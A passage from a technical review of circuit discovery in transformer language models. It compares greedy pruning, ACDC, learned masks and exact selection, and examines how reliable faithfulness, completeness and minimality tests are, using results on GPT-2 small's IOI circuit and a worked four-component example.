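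The damage fits the labels, but the labelling rule mislabels some connections. Greedy noising keeps one connection of an OR gate and denoising keeps them all, so the one that noising keeps appears in both circuits and is labelled ADDER. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also doesn't cover other kinds of gate, such as XOR. Their counts of each type, which are nearly equal for greedy search, are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

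The labels match what researchers already knew about the IOI heads. In the circuit that ACDC found, OR gates almost always joined heads from the same functional group, while AND gates usually joined heads from different groups.

OR gates should also make circuits vary between runs, because the search arbitrarily keeps one of the gate's inputs. To test this, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between each pair. They compared ordinary noising with a combined search that measures every connection in both directions. At 1,000 connections on IOI, two ACDC circuits differed by an average of 21.8 more connections with noising alone than with the combined search. This gap was 89.6 connections for learned masks and only 4.7 for gradient scores.

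Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to the search order in ACDC and to the masks' starting values in the learned method. An extra difference of 22 connections is small between circuits of 1,000, so order dependence probably doesn't change most of an ACDC circuit. It matters more to a researcher trying to identify which of several similar heads performs the computation. The combined search gave circuits about as faithful as those from noising alone at the same size, but it needs two tests for each connection.

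### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144, while a forward greedy search needs only 3,419 tests. A cleverer method might avoid checking all the sets for some models, but there are good reasons to doubt that any method can do so for every model.

Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 features of the prompt, each component detects a few of them, and the model gives the right answer only if every feature is detected. The smallest circuit is then the smallest set of components that together detect all 20 features. Finding it is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If the logit difference instead grew by 1 for each feature detected, F would be monotone and submodular, and greedy addition would have its 63% guarantee.

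Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even for multilayer perceptrons, under standard assumptions, and that some are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so circuits in a particular trained model could be easier to find.

### What greedy pruning can guarantee

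If the smallest circuit can't be found, it may still be possible to find one that is minimal in a weaker sense. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality. Each depends on a fixed test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit keeps at least 90% of the logit difference.

They illustrate them with a model that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

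v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here only if it gives x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | What must be true of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
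| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

On this model, greedy pruning keeps five components when v₁ alone would be enough. It can remove only v₆, whatever order it uses, because removing any other single component changes the output. A second pass can't improve the result. Removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave the output unchanged, but greedy pruning never tests pairs.

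In general, one pass tests each component once and is guaranteed only to encounter a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Repeating passes until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, the worst case is over 500 million tests. A binary search procedure, which Hadad and colleagues credit to Adolfi and colleagues, is much faster but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

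A single pass does much better if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the result is then subset-minimal. Suppose the search kept component i because the circuit was unfaithful without it. Any later circuit without i is a subset of that unfaithful circuit. If the smaller circuit were faithful, the larger one would be too, because the test is monotone. Therefore no group that includes i can be removed later without making the circuit unfaithful, and the same is true of every component the search kept.

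These guarantees don't directly apply to ACDC, because it compares each circuit with the previous one instead of applying a fixed test. Components like the Negative Name Movers also make an ordinary test based on logit difference non-monotone, since adding them can lower a circuit's logit difference below the threshold.

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by setting a stricter requirement, that the circuit match the model for every input in a continuous region and for every replacement value from a region at least as large. The possible replacement values must also satisfy a technical condition about combining them. They check each candidate circuit with software that proves properties of neural networks.

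The proofs take a lot of computation even for small image classifiers. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, finding a circuit with a proof that covered a region of inputs took 612 seconds on average, while testing sampled inputs took 0.31 seconds. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, but only 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling remained valid across the whole region. The method is currently too slow for large language models, so researchers who prune those models have no comparable guarantee.

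The same work also gives a way to check how much larger a greedy circuit is than the smallest possible one. A blocking set is a group of components whose joint removal breaks every circuit, so any faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. The size of the smallest group that meets this condition is therefore a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the greedy circuit matched this limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit existed.

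The four-component example behaves the same way. If a circuit must keep at least 2.05, the smallest blocking sets are D alone, P alone, and N with B. Every faithful circuit therefore needs D, P and either N or B, so the smallest circuits are {D, N, P} and {D, B, P}, the second of which is built around the backup. A researcher can't tell which of the two the intact model uses, even by applying the strongest kind of minimality.

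### An evolutionary search compared with greedy pruning

*Explaining the Explainer* compares greedy pruning with a search over all components together. Each circuit is meant to make a transformer that writes formulas produce one symbol, such as "sin" or "log". The greedy method sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, removing components that seem unnecessary, until a sweep changes nothing.

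The alternative is an evolutionary algorithm. Each round, it samples 40 candidate circuits, scores them by size with a heavy penalty for falling below a performance threshold, and shifts the next sample towards the best candidates. After 250 rounds it has scored 10,000 circuits. A final greedy pass on the best one rarely makes it any smaller.

Greedy and evolutionary search were both run on the same 24 combinations of symbol, patching method and performance measure. The evolutionary circuit was smaller in 22 of them, the same size in one and larger by one component in the last. Evolutionary circuits averaged 66 components and greedy circuits 83. Two of the greedy circuits worked on the expressions used for the search but failed on new ones, while the evolutionary circuits for the same two cases worked on the new expressions.

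A reduction of about a fifth is substantial, but the evolutionary search used much more computation to achieve it. The circuits' sizes and percentages imply that the searched part of the model has just under 120 components, so a greedy sweep needs at most about 120 tests. Even 20 sweeps would need less than a quarter as many tests as the evolutionary search. The gain may also be specific to this model. Its circuits contain 40% to 78% of the components, which allows many different choices of which to include, and the paper suggests that the model's vocabulary of about 20 symbols forces it to spread information widely.

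The paper also ranks components by the single-component patching score that it calls "direct logit attribution", which isn't DLA. When the researchers started with everything patched and restored components in order of this score, the first 50 brought no improvement for "sin", as you would expect if many components have to be present together, like D and N.

### Exact selection from the same scores

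In a different experiment, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) keeps the connection scores the same and replaces only the greedy selection with an integer linear program. Each connection gets a variable that is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 if not. A solver finds the connected circuit with the highest total score that stays within a maximum number of connections. The scores are averaged gradients, and the greedy method it replaces is the backwards construction of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov.

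They judged the results with two measures from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, both of which combine scores from circuits of many sizes. The first is the distance from the full model's behaviour (lower is better), and the second is the circuit's performance on the task (higher is better). A circuit can outperform the full model because it may leave out components that lower performance.

The last column of the table shows results for greedy selection with filtered scores. The researchers recalculated each score on ten random resamples of the data and kept only connections whose scores were consistently positive or negative. For GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of the connections changed sign between samples.

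| Model and task | Distance: greedy | Distance: exact | Performance: greedy | Performance: exact | Performance: greedy with filtered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.037 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.065 | 5.44 | 5.35 | 5.61 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.135 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
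| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.125 | 1.822 | 1.824 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.048 | 1.922 | 1.920 | 1.98 |

Exact selection alone was better than greedy selection in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. Filtering the scores improved performance in all six cases but increased the distance from the full model in four of them, in one case more than elevenfold. For each measure, the researchers chose the best combination of methods and tested it on new data, where it was better than the greedy baseline in four of six cases.

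Nikankin and colleagues report that exact selection found circuits that had much higher total scores but weren't much more faithful. The four-component example shows how this can happen. Suppose the circuit is limited to four connections and selection uses absolute gradient scores. Exact selection picks D → N, N → output, N → B and B → output, which total 4.0 and keep 2.0 of the logit difference. The greedy method ends up with D → N, N → output and P → output, which total only 3.1 but keep the full 2.6.

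The exact method solves the selection problem correctly, but the total score poorly predicts what the circuit will do. The connection N → B scores highly because changing it in the intact model changes B's output, yet including it in this circuit adds nothing. As long as scores ignore how connections interact, a better optimiser can simply select more connections whose scores are too high. Nikankin and colleagues also found that exact selection becomes slow when there are many connections, whereas the greedy method is fast and always gives a valid, connected circuit.

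### Measuring again after each removal

Greedy methods also differ a lot from each other. ACDC measures each connection in the circuit that remains at that step, while a greedy search on gradient scores uses measurements taken before it removes anything. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compared both with a learned method on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small.

Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to prune a list of 3,000 connections selected by gradient scores. The network can cut up to 30 connections at once, or all of one component's remaining outgoing connections. It can't restore a connection, but its training rewards small circuits and penalises those that fall below a faithfulness target, so it can learn to avoid cuts that lead to worse circuits later.

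The table gives the number of connections each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, where 1 means the circuit's predictions match the full model's. If a method fell short of 0.9, its faithfulness is in brackets.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy on gradient scores | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
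| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Python docstrings | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 3,000 (just under 0.9) | 290 |
| Country capitals | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

Greedy search on gradient scores was about as good as ACDC for the first three behaviours, and it needs no further runs of the model once it has the scores. For IOI, its circuit was nearly five times as large as ACDC's. The gradient scores seem to work well when a few connections account for most of the behaviour, and badly when the behaviour depends on many connections.

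ACDC found smaller circuits than the learned method on nine of the ten behaviours and missed the faithfulness target on the tenth, country capitals. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the size difference, because Khadka chose the smallest ACDC circuit that reached 0.9 faithfulness, while the learned circuits often exceeded 0.9. On IOI, for example, the learned circuit reached 0.96 and ACDC's reached 0.90.

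For each behaviour, ACDC took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes, and the trained network took about 2,500. But training the network took about 600,000 passes, and adapting it to each of the seven behaviours outside its training set took about 40,000 more. Khadka presents the result as evidence that a network can learn a pruning procedure that transfers to new behaviours, and doesn't claim a saving in total computation.

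The learned circuits also include connections that a fixed ranking misses. Between 30% and 50% of their connections had gradient scores too low for a circuit of the same size built from the top-scoring connections. Removing these connections made the learned circuits less faithful on nine of the ten behaviours. Khadka also found that the learned circuits were at least as faithful as the top-scoring circuits on nine of the ten.

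### Choosing all the connections together

The strongest published case against greedy search comes from learned masks. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every connection a number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted values. Training adjusts all the numbers together to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's while pushing as many numbers as possible to 0. A final cut-off determines which connections to keep. Each connection's number can therefore depend on the others throughout the search.

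On IOI prompts built from 30 sentence templates, this method matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer connections. On two easier tasks, IOI with a single template and a task about gendered pronouns, the learned masks were clearly more faithful only for very small circuits. For larger circuits, they were about as faithful as ACDC and gradient scores.

Learned masks are also practical for models with too many connections to test one by one. Bhaskar and colleagues applied them to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million connections, and found circuits that used about 0.04% of those connections and matched the full model's performance on a logic task.

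Choosing the connections together still leaves the choice between interchangeable ones arbitrary. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, learned masks varied more between runs than ACDC did, because the masks' random starting values partly determined which connection of an OR gate survived. A researcher who switches from greedy search to learned masks may get a smaller circuit, but should still run the search several times before claiming that a particular head is essential.

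## How can a circuit found this way be checked?

A greedy search returns a circuit whether or not that circuit describes what the model does. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a finished circuit. A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if all of its components are needed.

### Three tests and the mistakes they catch

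Write F(S) for the average logit difference when the components in S compute normally and the experimenter patches all the others. Let C be the circuit and M the whole model, and write C \ K for the circuit without the components in a set K. The tests use three quantities:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, where K is any part of C

minimality score of v = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|, where K is any part of C without v

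A circuit is faithful if its faithfulness gap is small, and complete if its incompleteness is small for every K. It is minimal if, for every component v, at least one K makes v's minimality score large.

In the four-component example, pruning from the input forwards gave the circuit D, B and P. This circuit keeps 81% of the behaviour, so a researcher who required 80% would accept it, even though the intact model uses N and not B.

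The completeness test exposes the problem when K is B:

| Removed from both | D, B and P | Whole model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| P | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Removing B doesn't change the whole model's output but eliminates most of the circuit's, so the circuit must be missing something that can replace B. The circuit made up of D, N and P also fails. Removing N leaves that circuit with 0.6 and the model with 2.1, a gap of 1.5. Only the set of all four components passes for every K. The completeness test therefore detects a missing alternative but, unlike direct logit attribution, doesn't identify which alternative the intact model uses.

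Measuring faithfulness reveals cruder mistakes, such as a forward search that stops at P, having recovered 23% of the behaviour, or a set of top-scoring connections that don't join up.

A minimality test identifies components that can't have any effect in the circuit. N and P have the two highest DLA scores, but that pair fails the test because removing N changes nothing, whatever else is missing. The circuit made up of D, B and P passes, since removing either D or B lowers performance by 1.5 and removing P lowers it by 0.6.

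The set K in Wang and colleagues' minimality score allows a backup to count as necessary. In the full set of four, removing B causes no drop at first, but it causes a drop of 1.5 once N is gone. Hadad and colleagues' definitions have no such set, so B would count as superfluous under them. But Wang and colleagues' score does not detect groups whose effects cancel. In the XOR example, the circuit v₁, v₂ and v₃ passes because removing only v₂ breaks it, although v₁ alone would be enough.

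Some researchers now use a simpler version of completeness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) patches the circuit itself and measures how much of the behaviour the rest of the model keeps:

completeness = [F(M \ C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

The ideal value is 0. Removing the circuit of D, B and P leaves only N, which writes nothing without D, so the circuit gets a perfect score. This version tests only one K, the whole circuit, so it misses the gap that appears when K is B.

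The same work expresses faithfulness as a ratio, [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)], which is ideally 1. A ratio far above 1 is also a failure, because the circuit is then missing components that lower F in the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a ratio of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M.

### A completeness test that is itself greedy

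The 26-head IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Testing its completeness in full would mean checking about 67 million subsets K of its heads. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, whole functional groups such as the Name Movers, and subsets they built greedily.

The random sets and functional groups gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy sets gave gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference, which showed that it was incomplete. One of these sets contained heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three different groups. The researchers couldn't easily interpret such mixtures, so they didn't know what the circuit lacked.

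Their greedy procedure starts with an empty K. At each step it draws ten random heads from the rest of the circuit and adds one to K. The stated aim is to maximise incompleteness, but the published algorithm adds the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference, and compares the circuit with the model only afterwards. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the sets with the largest gaps.

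That rule can fail on D, B and P. Removing D or B changes the circuit by 1.5, so they tie for the first step. If the search picks B, it finds the gap of 2.0. If it picks D, the circuit and the model both fall to 0.6 and no later step produces a gap, so the largest gap it finds is the initial 0.5. A rule that maximised the gap directly would choose B.

A large gap is a valid counterexample no matter how the search found it. If the gap is small, we know only that this search did not find a counterexample, because a greedy test can miss combinations for the same reasons as a greedy search for circuits. Repeated runs with random candidates reduce this risk but don't remove it.

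The greedy test also failed to distinguish a better circuit from a worse one. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive version that had no Backup or Negative Name Movers and only two heads each from the Induction and Duplicate Token groups. The naive circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Tests using random sets and functional groups showed that it was much less complete, but the greedy test gave both circuits similarly large gaps. So the easier tests are still informative after a circuit fails the hardest one.

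All 26 heads passed the minimality test at a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference, though some only barely. Removing Backup Name Mover 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had removed the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers. Head 9.6 passed because removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 once the other two Name Movers were gone. The score uses absolute values, so a harmful component can count as necessary.

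### How much depends on the replacement

The 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. They patched heads, used mean replacement, and treated each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed these choices one at a time.

The largest change came from patching connections instead of heads. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, but they patched only the heads outside it, which left every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those that weren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues patched every connection outside the circuit and kept the token positions, the circuit recovered well over 100% of the logit difference on the median prompt.

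The four-component example shows how this can happen. Suppose a circuit contains all four components and every connection except N → B. No component is outside the circuit, so patching by component leaves the logit difference at 2.6, or 100%. Patching the missing connection gives B the input it would receive if N had written nothing, so B adds its 1.5 and the logit difference rises to 4.1, or 158%. Missing connections of this kind might explain the IOI result, but the experiment doesn't test that.

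Other choices also affected the IOI score:

- Resample replacement gave lower scores than mean replacement. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers patched heads but not when they patched connections.
- Patching at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit.
- Using more prompts to calculate the mean raised the score.
- Prompts that repeat the first name scored higher than prompts that repeat the second.

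The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. They also found wide variation between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if its logit difference is far too large on some prompts and far too small on others.

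A circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays seemed to work or fail depending on the replacement values. Resample replacement gave 0% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. Its values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. Mean replacement gave a much higher score. This result doesn't refute the original researchers' claim, because they wanted to locate where recall happens, not to find a full circuit.

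Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. With zero replacement, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while with mean replacement over similar prompts it only has to choose the right name. In one Tracr model, for example, a connection carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Zero replacement destroys this information and resample replacement preserves it, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only under zero replacement.

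They recommend patching connections if the circuit is a set of connections, and taking token positions into account if the circuit specifies them. They see no generally correct answer for the other choices, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of the procedure.

### Can faithfulness prefer the worse circuit?

If the replacement shifted all faithfulness scores equally, researchers could still use them to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores rank circuits correctly.

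Each circuit received two scores. The first was faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured by how close the circuit's output distribution was to the model's. The second was held-out performance, which for most tasks was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts. Held-out performance always used resample replacement, but the replacement used for faithfulness varied. Two circuits of equal size were "misranked" if the more faithful one had lower held-out performance.

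They first compared circuits without a search, by taking published circuits and swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in each for others. With resample replacement, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. For the greater-than task, switching to zero replacement raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%.

They then ran four search methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks and compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task. The table gives the share of pairs that were misranked and, in brackets, the average loss of held-out performance in those pairs, in percentage points.

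| Search method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| Averaged gradient scores | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Learned masks | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The 11.75-point loss applies only to circuits from learned masks that faithfulness misranked under zero replacement. With resample replacement, following the faithfulness score lost one or two points on average when it misranked a pair, which happened in at most a quarter of pairs. With zero replacement, the error rates were close to 50%.

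Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". Patching everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the changed inputs. In the four-component example, B contributes to the circuit only because the experimenter has patched N.

To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs and searched for connections outside the circuits where restoring the intact model's values corrected the ranking on the validation prompts. They then restored the same connections on the held-out prompts, which corrected the ranking for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. The wrong rankings therefore depended on the replaced values, sometimes on only a few of them. But the search made up to 50 attempts per pair, so the 96%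 isn't the success rate of an arbitrary restoration.

Held-out performance is also an imperfect standard, because it too comes from a patched model and context distortion can affect it. It can disagree with faithfulness for harmless reasons, since a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves the answer the same. But changing the faithfulness measure doesn't eliminate the misranking. Under resample replacement, logit difference and probability difference misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the pairs from the four methods, compared with 18.0% for the main measure.

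### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether getting different circuits from two runs of a search means that the model has two mechanisms. It uses a copying task in which the model reads a sequence of unrelated words, sees the beginning of the sequence again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time.

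The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a control set that followed natural frequencies. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had different connections, and circuits for rare words were consistently larger.

But when the researchers tested the circuits on words from other bands, they found no reliable sign of specialisation. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band gave different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues explain that small differences in the data can change which of several redundant connections greedy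 pruning keeps.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. In six of the models, the rules depended on different components, and the same procedure detected the difference in all six. On the copying task, the smallest advantage it could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model, so smaller specialisations remain possible. The procedure also didn't compare token positions or features inside a component.

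The evaluation method could have hidden these results. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the connections ACDC had selected. The extra connections make different circuits look equally good, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that the selected connections are enough on their own.

Two circuits can be interchangeable even if the intact model uses only one of them. If B compensated fully for N, a transfer test would not distinguish {D, B, P} from {D, N, P}, the circuit that the intact model uses.

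### Are circuits consistent and specific?

A circuit could also pass the three tests because it contains components that the model needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked components with one of two gradient-based methods and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. They measured consistency as the average share of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they removed circuits by setting their outputs to zero:

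specificity gap = [accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit] − [average accuracy lost when removing another task's circuit]

They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs. The table gives the results for ranking by averaged gradients, then by relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

| Unit | Median consistency | Specificity gap, percentage points |
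|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely task-specific, since removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were task-specific, except on IOI, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

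Much of the overlap came from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components when the researchers used averaged gradients, and 14 of these were MLPs. The finding therefore may not apply to circuits made only of attention heads, such as Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The researchers also ranked components by gradient scores, so a greedy search that measures again after each removal might give circuits more specific to each task.

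The ranking method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (components in both circuits divided by components in either). With averaged gradients alone, the circuits of two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and composition, and for most tasks the circuit mattered more. This shows that the components are important, but only a comparison with other tasks can show whether their importance is specific to this one.

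### A checking procedure

The five steps below apply to any circuit found by greedy search. Each includes its result for D, B and P and the supporting evidence.

1. **Patch each component in both directions.** The gap between N's two effects suggests that something compensates for its loss. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements of the IOI heads support this step.

2. **Report DLA scores beside the patching effects.** Look for components outside the circuit with high DLA scores, and components inside it that score near 0 on every measure. N and B fit these descriptions exactly. Published experiments show that the two scores often disagree, but using the disagreement to detect a backup in the circuit is an inference from the example.

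3. **Compute the set remainder of the circuit, and of everything left out.** For D, B and P, both are 0, so this step misses the mistake. It would catch a search that dropped both N and B, which have a set remainder of 1.5. Gong and colleagues measured a similar positive remainder for the IOI name-copying heads. Using the remainder as a routine check is an inference.

4. **Run the search again in another order.** Pruning the example from the output backwards gives D, N and P instead. For each component that only one of the circuits contains, remove it from both that circuit and the whole model, and compare the results. For B, this gives the gap of 2.0. Published work shows that repeated searches choose different connections, and Makou and colleagues suggest keeping those that most runs select. Treating the components that change as possible substitutes for each other, and testing them in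 this way, is an inference.

5. **Test the circuit on held-out prompts, including new sentence forms.** Fix the replacement in advance, patch the same kind of unit that the circuit specifies, and include random circuits of the same size for comparison. D, B and P would pass whenever B compensated on the new prompts too. Published evidence supports this step. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that an IOI circuit chosen by gradient scores on two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. It was poor even on its own kind of prompt, so the example shows how much the score can vary, not how well a good circuit transfers. Random circuits provide a useful baseline. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a 189-head circuit gave the right label an average margin of 0.89 under resample replacement,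 compared with −0.64 for a random set. The intact model's margin was only 0.55, so the circuit clearly beat the random set but still didn't reproduce the model's behaviour.
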